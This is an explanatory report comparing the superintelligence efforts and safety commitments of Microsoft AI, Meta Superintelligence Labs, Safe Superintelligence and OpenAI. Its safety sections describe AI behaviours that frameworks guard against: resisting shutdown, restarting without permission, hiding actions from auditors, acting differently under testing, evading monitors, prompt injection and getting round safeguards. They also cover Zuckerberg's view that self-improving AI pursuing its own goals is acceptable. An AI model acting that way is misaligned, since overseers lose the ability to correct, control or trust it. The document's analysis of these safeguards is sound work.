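# Microsoft's Superintelligence Team Compared with Meta Superintelligence Labs, Safe Superintelligence and OpenAI

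## How the four organisations came to pursue superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans. Four American organisations have made it a stated goal: OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Meta Superintelligence Labs, part of the company that owns Facebook; and the MAI Superintelligence Team at Microsoft AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, says his company's team, the newest of the four, is building "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that serves people and stays under their control.

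The older term artificial general intelligence (AGI) recurs throughout this history and should be distinguished from superintelligence. Suleyman defines AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond it. Others use the terms more loosely. Axios, in *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, used both for systems that equal or surpass human intelligence. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'*, described superintelligence as potentially wiser than all of humanity combined and thought the label was, for now, "better marketing than science".

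Alignment and containment are separate parts of AI safety, and a developer can do well at one but not the other. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend. Containment means securing and limiting the system so that people stay in control of it, whatever its goals turn out to be.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the declared goal of building AGI. Its 2018 charter, quoted in Willison's (2026) *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding standard, because it requires systems to outperform people rather than match them. OpenAI's AGI is therefore closer to Suleyman's superintelligence than the two terms suggest.

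OpenAI began writing publicly about superintelligence in 2023. In May, chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published an essay on how governments might oversee it. In July, the company set up a Superalignment team, since disbanded, to work out how to control it. OpenAI's goal remained AGI until January 2025, when Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI and was beginning to look beyond it to superintelligence. Goldman and Kahn point out that OpenAI had not yet released a model that achieved AGI when it made superintelligence its goal.

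By then OpenAI was a very large business. In October 2025 it reorganised its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent was worth about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole corporation. OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of computing services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The newer entrants measure themselves against OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude.

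### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, half a year after he and other board members tried and failed to remove Altman. In June he founded SSI with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It was the first of the four to make superintelligence its whole business, some months before Altman changed his aim. The founders promised one goal and one product, with no commercial releases on the way, and called this a straight shot. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that they also used the phrase "scale in peace", and that SSI published no research for two years.

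In 2025 SSI raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company that year, but SSI declined. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) links to an account of the offer. Gross, a co-founder and the chief executive, left for Meta's new laboratory in mid-2025, and Sutskever succeeded him.

SSI's position changed most on 27 July 2026, when it announced an investment from the chipmaker Nvidia. Neither company disclosed the sum, according to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Globes and 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, both put it at about $5 billion. SSI expects the money to increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. Before the deal, SSI relied mainly on Google's chips; it now gets access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform. The tenfold increase is relative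 to SSI's own computing power, so it does not show how SSI will compare with Meta or OpenAI.

SSI explained the timing by saying that its research was now worth scaling. Nvidia, which had rare access to that research, spoke of significant milestones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Because few outsiders have seen the work, Nvidia's statement is some evidence of progress, but it is weakened by Nvidia's interest in selling the hardware on which SSI will spend the money. SSI has raised more than $7 billion in total, though it is unclear whether that figure includes Nvidia's stake. The company employs a little over 50 people in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

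In August 2026, SSI appeared to be about to release its first model. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides is an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that the model would come out that month. Then Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another backer, wrote that he had just gained access to what would be the year's most important release. Casado did not name the model or its maker, but readers assumed he meant SSI, partly because of a separate, unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

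Continual learning would differ substantially from how ordinary language models work. Their weights, the numbers that determine their answers, stay fixed once training ends, and whatever a user tells them sits in a temporary text window that disappears with the conversation. Globes described SSI's apparent solution as a model that updates its weights while it reads, but this description rests on speculation by outside experts. As of early December 2026, no release had been reported, and SSI had no publicly known model, product or revenue.

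### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta turned to superintelligence after its Llama 4 models met a lukewarm reception in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, began asking people outside the company for advice, including Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts their exchange as the two men recalled it. They spoke for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first principle was that a laboratory needs few people, provided they are exceptionally good, and its second was a willingness to start over.

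Zuckerberg took Wang's advice and hired him as Meta's chief AI officer. Meta also bought a stake in Scale AI for about $14 billion, and in June 2025 it regrouped its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs under Wang's leadership. Part of the job was to persuade leading researchers to leave their employers, and Gross was among those who joined. Meta's stated goal is to give each person "personal superintelligence".

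No other company in this history is spending quite as much out of its own business as Meta. It expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, nearly double the $72.2 billion of 2025. Those totals cover all of its investment in buildings and equipment, so they overstate what the laboratory receives, but AI is the reason for the rise. Wang recalled that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside many times at the end of 2025 to warn that the results would be "very, very bad in financial terms" if the model failed.

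The laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Muse, an app built around a personal AI agent, launched in the United States on 8 September and passed 2.5 million downloads within about two weeks. On 12 October, about sixteen months after the laboratory was founded, Meta released Muse Wonder, the first of the laboratory's models that the company calls frontier-class, meaning level with the best available.

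### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft was the last of the four to pursue superintelligence because, until October 2025, its partnership with OpenAI included a promise not to. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025).

As part of the bargain, OpenAI agreed in 2019 to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so it mattered what counted as AGI and who decided. The charter's definition was too loose to settle a commercial dispute. Willison recounts that The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed on a more concrete definition, based on profit. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems capable of generating the maximum returns due to its earliest investors, about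 $100 billion. Only OpenAI could declare that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so early.

The contract also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI itself and from training any model above a certain computing threshold. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told Fortune. Goldman and Kahn explain that the agreement defined the threshold by the calculations a model performs, a rough measure of the computing power used to train it. The threshold made the ban harder to avoid, because it applied however a project was described, and the most capable models had generally been among those that took the most computing power to train. Microsoft continued to build smaller language models and systems for images and voice.

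A new agreement of 28 October 2025 removed the ban, and Microsoft may now pursue AGI alone or with other partners (OpenAI, 2025). A compute limit still applies, but only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI has declared AGI. That limit is significantly above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

The agreement also made a declaration of AGI much less risky for Microsoft. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 either way, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft kept its 27 percent stake. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and any claim on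 OpenAI's consumer hardware.

Six months later, on 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that loosened the arrangement again. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads those words as the end of the AGI clause, which seems right for the payments, since no declaration by OpenAI can now stop them. The announcement did not mention the compute limit on models built with OpenAI's property.

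### Microsoft's team and its models

Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team on 6 November 2025, nine days after the ban ended. He had come to Microsoft in March 2024 from Inflection, a start-up he had founded. Karén Simonyan, who made the same move, became the team's chief scientist. In March 2026 Microsoft reorganised its Copilot assistant business, which left Suleyman freer to concentrate on superintelligence and in-house models. GeekWire reported that Microsoft also hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and several of his colleagues. By August, *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) was describing Farhadi as the team's leader. Suleyman remains chief executive of Microsoft AI, the larger unit that includes the team.

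Farhadi describes the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency, meaning that Microsoft should be able to build its own frontier models and tune them for particular industries. Suleyman used the same word at the launch and expected the company to need several years to get there. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also wants to cut costs by using MAI models in Copilot, Outlook and Excel, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella shares MAI AI strategy* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

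Microsoft is still far from financially independent of OpenAI. An analysis of company filings found that around 70 percent of its AI business depends entirely on OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). In the quarter to the end of September 2026, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11 percent of its total revenue and more than it earned from Xbox, according to Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. These figures measure sources of revenue, so Microsoft could in principle run all its own products on MAI models and still depend on OpenAI as a customer.

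Microsoft's models are best judged by MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it presented at its Build conference in 2026, which does not put the company level with OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft said that people in blind tests preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that it matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on coding. *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that both claims still needed independent replication in June. Even if they are true, Anthropic has since surpassed both of those models with Claude Fable. Microsoft AI (2026) advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as "competitive" in reasoning and sells it at a mid-range price.

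MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced on 15 October 2026, may come closer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion at a time, because its "mixture of experts" design routes each piece of text through a small part of the network. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the base model beneath OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his remarks from Business Insider in *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). Microsoft ran the comparison privately, using technical information it holds about OpenAI's models.

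A base model, though, has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns patterns from huge quantities of text and images. Much of what users notice in a finished model, especially its reasoning and its ability to carry out long tasks, comes from later training. OpenAI, meanwhile, has moved on to its GPT-6 models. At the launch in November 2025, Suleyman told Axios that it would be "a good year or two" before the team was producing frontier models. The team could meet that timetable with MAI-Base-2 if the later training goes as well as the first stage did.

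## What each organisation wants superintelligence to do, and how independently

Microsoft AI describes the superintelligence it wants as narrower than a general-purpose model such as MAI-Base-2. When Suleyman (2025) announced the team, he wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* of systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on how far they act by themselves. The other three organisations do not confine their goals to particular fields. They differ from one another mostly over who should direct the system and how much it may direct itself.

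### Microsoft's case for limits

Suleyman does not want to build a general superintelligence that keeps learning how to learn. Such a system would probably keep improving until it far exceeded people at every activity. Because it would keep changing, its developers would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every other laboratory, start-up and government would have to do the same. Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer about how to guarantee this.

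He concludes that developers should start from particular problems instead. He thinks a series of systems focused on separate fields, with real restrictions on their autonomy, would be easier to align and contain and would still deliver almost all the benefits. He names three starting areas. In medicine, he expects expert-level diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in hospitals, to become available everywhere. In energy, AI would help design batteries and materials and make fusion work, and he predicts cheap, abundant renewable generation and storage before 2040. The third area is an AI companion for everyone who wants one, which would help people learn, get things done and cope with everyday strain, and would push back when that was in the user's interest.

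This argument is attractive because it does not require anyone to solve the alignment of a general superintelligence first. A system that can only ask about symptoms and order tests has few ways to do damage, and doctors can check its answers against what later turns out to be wrong with the patient. But much of the safety depends on the system actually being narrow, and two of Suleyman's three areas are hard to keep narrow. A system that can invent batteries and help with fusion needs a good deal of physics, chemistry and engineering, and a companion has no fixed subject.

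### Meta's case for personal superintelligence

Zuckerberg worries more about too few people controlling a system than about the system being too general. In his July 2025 letter on personal superintelligence, quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence became "a tool for personal empowerment" or a force for "replacing large swaths of society". He developed the argument in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a much longer letter dated 10 August 2026.

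Zuckerberg argues there that people hold different values, and that no technical method can align one system with all of them. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. He would therefore give everyone their own agent and rely on a balance of power for safety. His example is a lawsuit in which one side alone has a superintelligent lawyer and could win with the weaker case. If everyone had one, he expects justice would be fairer than it is today, when the two sides often have unequal resources. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business.

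Meta's agents would work around the clock on each user's health, career, finances and relationships. Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to contribute more through invention than through automation. He argues that computing power will always be limited, so a company that uses it to automate an existing job can't use that power for anything else. If AI can invent very valuable things, he thinks that will often be the better use.

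For Zuckerberg, alignment means that an agent shares its user's goals rather than Meta's, within legal and safety limits. He adds that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests. He infers that if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals. This inference is weak because wide use would show that the agents satisfy people in ordinary circumstances, but a system can do that while serving people badly in ways they cannot see.

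The courtroom example is more persuasive, but it depends on a judge, rules and an opponent who can respond, and someone who releases a pathogen faces no such opponent. Zuckerberg does treat biological risk separately. He wants tighter control of harmful physical materials and faster development of cures, and would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear.

### Safe Superintelligence and the straight shot

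Nine months earlier, Sutskever had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he thought a world of personal agents would be precarious. Each person's AI might earn their money, argue for them in politics and send back a short report. The person would reply, "Great, keep it up," but would no longer be taking part. His long-term solution, which he said he did not like, was for people to become partly AI through brain implants, so that they would understand whatever their AI systems understood.

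Safe Superintelligence's founders promised one goal and one product to keep the company out of what Sutskever called a "rat race", in which companies that sell AI have to make difficult trade-offs. They reasoned that a laboratory with nothing to sell can concentrate on research and wait until it is ready to release anything.

By November 2025, Sutskever was less sure of this plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended a straight shot to superintelligence, he answered, "Maybe." He said the plan might change because the work could take a long time, and guessed 5 to 20 years for a system that could learn as well as a human and then become superhuman. He also now placed more value on releasing AI in stages. He argued that people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI from reading an essay, and that governments and the public will respond to it only when they see it working. Even a straight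 shot would end in a gradual release, he said, so the question was what SSI should release first.

Ilya Sutskever's idea of superintelligence makes a gradual release hard to avoid. He pictures a system that can learn any job rather than one that already knows them all. He compared it to a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little and goes out to learn programming or medicine. Much of that learning would happen by trial and error after release, so SSI could not fully test beforehand what the system would become.

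SSI would therefore depend heavily on what the system cares about. Sutskever proposed an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thought this might be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient and might understand other beings the same way it understands itself. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not keep humans in control. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion. He added that capping the power of the most powerful systems would help, but he did not know how to do it.

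In December 2026, Suleyman told a conference that only something with a biological pain network can suffer, and that machines merely imitate stories of suffering (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). He thinks that humans matter more than AI, and that a model would be much harder to control if it asked how it felt about a situation.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

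OpenAI's most urgent use for advanced AI is AI research. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman described the help AI already gave researchers as an early form of recursive self-improvement. He wanted developers to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. That October he set goals of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025).

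OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

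OpenAI was assessing its own progress, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and these two figures measure running time and spending rather than discoveries. Its data on completed tasks are more informative. Agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents also did very little high-level planning. These results seem to justify the word "intern", but they are weaker evidence that the 2028 target is on schedule, because an automated researcher would presumably have to choose what to study, and people still make that choice at OpenAI.

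OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explained the priority on the same day in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that the company could make its models better at mathematics with more effort, but that it puts self-improvement and automated alignment research first. He argued that progress on alignment has usually come together with progress in AI generally, so an automated researcher could advance both. He also expects defenders to need powerful, aligned AI against attackers who have their own AI. His two other goals for the company are to deliver the benefits of science and economic growth and to give each person "a personal AGI", which is close to what Zuckerberg promises.

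### Recursive self-improvement

Pachocki says that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the same essay he says that greatly accelerating AI research is not necessarily the right choice for the field as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and it leaves open whether a rapid version would be desirable. It says it will keep building towards this capability under human supervision, and will slow down or stop if it cannot make a system safe enough.

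Zuckerberg accepts the same competitive pressure. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta had begun to see its systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably (reprinted in MacDailyNews, *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, 2025). By August 2026 he believed that once AI could improve itself, any laboratory that did not give substantial computing power to self-improvement would fall behind. His solution is to build much more computing power, so that Meta and like-minded companies could stay competitive while committing the "significant majority" of their capacity to people's own goals. The newsletter Sources singled out this solution as the most novel part of the letter.

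In September he restated this as a safety measure. According to Kanchwala's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*, he wrote that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users rather than to recursive self-improvement, and called this one of the safer paths. But a company of Meta's size can spend most of its capacity on users and still run a very large self-improvement programme.

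The split may not be enough, even on Zuckerberg's own numbers. He supposes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. If such a system ran on 1 percent of the world's computing power and no other system had the improvement, it would have about as much intelligence as the other 99 percent. With 10 percent, it would have about eleven times as much as the rest. The balance of power would last only if the improvements quickly reached the systems that people direct.

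Zuckerberg allows self-improving AI more independence than OpenAI does. He writes that such a system is by definition advancing its own goals, and that this is not harmful in itself as long as people hold most of the power. He says laboratories should watch it carefully and coordinate if they see harmful behaviour. Weston and Foerster, two researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, prefer a different goal. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), they call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and propose that developers train AI to do research together with people, from the first idea to the experiment. Their proposal is closer to how OpenAI describes its researchers' work today than to Zuckerberg's account of where Meta is heading.

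Sutskever thinks the field has fixed on self-improving AI because it has "fewer ideas than companies", and he thinks an AI that cares about sentient life would be better to build. The two are not really alternatives because, as Patel pointed out to him, a system that can learn any job can learn AI research. Sutskever replied by talking about economic growth instead.

Suleyman thinks continuous self-improvement makes general superintelligence so hard to contain, but he does not promise in his essay to avoid such self-improvement. A strict limit on autonomy would rule out a system that directs its own development, but would still allow AI that helps Microsoft's researchers build the next model.

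### Medicine as a test of Microsoft's claim

Medicine is the best test of whether Microsoft's superintelligence is domain-specific, because Suleyman chose a medical system as his example. *Microsoft Charts Ambitious AI Vision Beyond OpenAI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites a Reuters report from the launch that the team would start with diagnosis and that Suleyman saw a "line of sight" to medical superintelligence within two to three years.

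The system is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that coordinates language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced it together with a test based on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Many tests of AI in medicine supply all the facts at once, but in this one the diagnostician, human or machine, has to decide which questions to ask, which medical tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis, while keeping costs down.

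MAI-DxO does this by having one language model play five doctors, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and revises it as evidence comes in. Another picks up to three tests per round to distinguish between these diseases. A third argues against the leading diagnosis so that the panel does not settle on it too early. A fourth looks for cheaper tests that would be equally informative, and the fifth reviews the panel's work.

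In one case, a patient had months of falls, leg weakness, bruising, bleeding gums and tooth loss. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, then ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

Microsoft first reported results in June 2025, when *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that MAI-DxO had solved up to 85 percent of the cases. It reached 85.5 percent when configured for maximum accuracy; a summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation gives 80 percent for a standard configuration with OpenAI's o3 model. A group of 21 British and American generalist doctors solved 19.9 percent. They worked under conditions few doctors would choose for a baffling case, since, as The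 Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes, they could not consult search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

The study that *Science* published in October 2026 made a fairer comparison. MAI-DxO solved 83 percent of the cases, while doctors solved 22 percent without reference material and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. References helped the doctors but closed only a small part of the gap. On records of more common complaints from an American emergency department, the system scored 80 percent, compared with 47 percent for the doctors.

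The doctors were again generalists, whereas hospitals usually pass such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was also a simulation and did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft plans to investigate that with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where real patients will interact with the system. The existing results are good evidence that MAI-DxO is better than generalists at working through recorded cases.

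Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is poor evidence for domain-specific superintelligence, because the models inside it are general-purpose. In 2025 Microsoft tried it with GPT, Llama, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. In a 2026 study the best performers were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), and much of the improvement in diagnosis came from stronger underlying models, though Microsoft's orchestration also helped. The system is narrow because Microsoft gives it a narrow task. The underlying model can also write software, and it is no easier to make safe when a hospital uses it for diagnosis.

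Microsoft's own models are mostly general too. The company advertises MAI-Thinking-1 and a programming model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, on the same website as Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). When Microsoft launched the superintelligence team, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) listed openings in general model-building, including the early and late stages of training, but none specific to medicine or energy. In December 2026, Suleyman predicted that models would outperform humans on many, if not most, digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest.

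Meta shares Microsoft's interest in health. Wang said in June 2026 that health would be the main thing distinguishing Meta's next models (The News International, *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models*, 2026). Microsoft's companion and Meta's personal agent also overlap considerably, although Suleyman puts more emphasis on a companion that disagrees with its user.

Microsoft's project with the Mayo Clinic fits Suleyman's description better. According to Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation*, the two are creating an advanced model specifically for healthcare, which Microsoft expects will improve Copilot Health, its consumer health service. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* reports that Copilot Health is not meant to diagnose patients.

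Microsoft's defenders can reply that this test takes "domain-specific" too literally. Suleyman wrote only that his systems would "tend towards" particular domains, but he was firmer that they should serve people, remain subordinate to them and have restricted autonomy. On that reading, a general model is acceptable if Microsoft gives it a defined purpose and keeps a person in charge, as with a diagnostic assistant that reports to a doctor.

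This position is coherent and fits Microsoft's products better than the literal one. But it gives up part of the original argument, that narrow systems are safer because they are narrow. A general model with a restricted job is safe only if the restrictions hold, and enforcing them is a containment problem even if the model never improves itself. MAI-DxO has not yet tested such restrictions much, because in the simulations it chose its own questions and tests and decided when to stop.

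## What each organisation has committed to on safety

Microsoft's most detailed plan for restricting its models is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft rulebook for how a model should behave. Microsoft AI opened it to public consultation on 14 September 2026. Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them, and some let outsiders check their work. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it may write excellent rules that its model doesn't follow, or test honestly against a threshold it set too high.

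### Rules for how models behave

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for AI models runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its core principle is that people matter more than AI (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes a chain of command with the code at the top, then the policies of the business deploying the model, then the user's preferences.

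Under the rules on human control, a model must never resist when people interrupt, correct or shut it down, and it must not hide its actions from auditors. When it works by itself, it needs an agreed stopping condition, and once that condition is met it may not continue or restart without new permission. Text it finds in files, on websites or in messages from other AI systems has no authority by default. This rule guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read.

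The draft also bans some actions outright, including autonomous cyberattacks and claims to be conscious, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. The ban on claiming consciousness is partly a safety measure. Suleyman (2026) argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* that a very capable system may be impossible to control if it believes that it is conscious and has rights. He criticises Anthropic for telling its model Claude, in a training document, that Claude's moral status is uncertain.

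Suleyman's argument is about how such a system would act, so it would still partly hold even if he were wrong to call AI systems "internally hollow". But a model that is banned from claiming to be conscious could still resist shutdown, so preventing that depends mainly on the rule against resisting.

If a model can finish a task only by seriously violating the code, it should fail the task. A few months earlier, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* also called for models to remain subordinate to people, but it emphasised that they must not refuse legitimate requests "under the guise of safety and compliance". The two positions are compatible as long as someone can decide which requests are legitimate, and under the code Microsoft makes the final decision.

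These rules do not yet apply to current models. Microsoft said in September that it was not using the draft to train its models, and it called the code a north star rather than a guarantee of how they perform now. The consultation was to last six weeks, and Microsoft promised a revised version towards the end of the year to guide models in 2027 and beyond. No revised version had been reported by early December. Once the code is in use, many breaches should be easy to recognise, such as an agent that restarts itself without permission. Hennis points out that the code does not change anyone's legal or contractual duties, so a customer who caught an MAI model breaking it would have no new claim against Microsoft.

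The code also applies only to MAI models and excludes other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. MAI-DxO, for example, worked best with OpenAI's models, which are subject to OpenAI's rules.

OpenAI has published such rules, called the Model Spec, since 2024 and does use them in training. The rules set a similar chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The 2025 version bars models from pursuing self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. Unlike Microsoft's draft, it tells models to avoid confident claims either way about whether they are conscious.

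Meta promised a model spec in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026, covering honesty, following instructions, accepting shutdown and not seeking coercive power. It also promised to test how well each frontier model follows the spec and to publish the results. Publishing these results would be valuable because outsiders could compare a model's behaviour with the rules, and Microsoft should make the same promise to test and publish when it revises its code.

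### Tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Microsoft runs general tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering several times during training and at least every six months afterwards. A model that reaches frontier level gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to draw out its full abilities and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may release a model only if its risks are low or medium after safeguards are applied. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough.

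On the autonomy scale, a model rates as high if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days and can recover from complex errors. It rates as critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. OpenAI's research agents finish some tasks that would take a researcher several days but often need help, so they would probably rate close to high.

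Microsoft has no such scale for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It added this risk to the framework in February 2026 and is still working out how to test for it and how much of it to accept. Without a threshold, no particular test result would oblige Microsoft to stop. This is the most serious gap in the framework, because Suleyman's case for humanist superintelligence depends on containment.

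Meta has gone further here. Its framework concentrates on the risk that the company could lose control by becoming unable to judge a model's safety before release or to monitor the model in use. Meta first checks whether a model can complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, change its behaviour when it is being tested, or carry out a second, conflicting task alongside its main one. A model that can do any of these faces harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evading a monitoring system.

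Meta also gives examples of the scores it would accept, which is unusually open, but the scores are lenient. A model should score at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50 percent on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. For biological weapons, it should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on one set of dangerous questions. When someone uses typical techniques for getting round its safeguards, the minimum falls to 40 percent, so a model could give in to 60 percent of such attempts and still pass. Meta calls these numbers illustrative and says it may raise the biological ones where the risk is greater.

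The April revision also relaxed Meta's responses to the two highest risk levels. For a critical risk, "Stop" in the 2025 version became "Develop with Mitigations". For a high risk, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". Critics can reasonably call this a retreat, though Meta still may not continue unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The revision also lowered the thresholds, so more models should trigger the rules. Previously a model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but now it is generally enough that it would "substantially contribute" to one.

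Much then depends on who decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At Meta, the decision is made by either Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, who also runs the laboratory that builds the models, or the director of alignment and risk, who reports to him. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance decide, based on a written case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is somewhat better, because they do not lead the team whose model they are judging.

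The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with a "high" capability, and during development if the capability is "critical". For self-improvement, the critical level includes a superhuman research agent, or a sustained fivefold increase in how fast OpenAI produces new model generations. The company committed to halting development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

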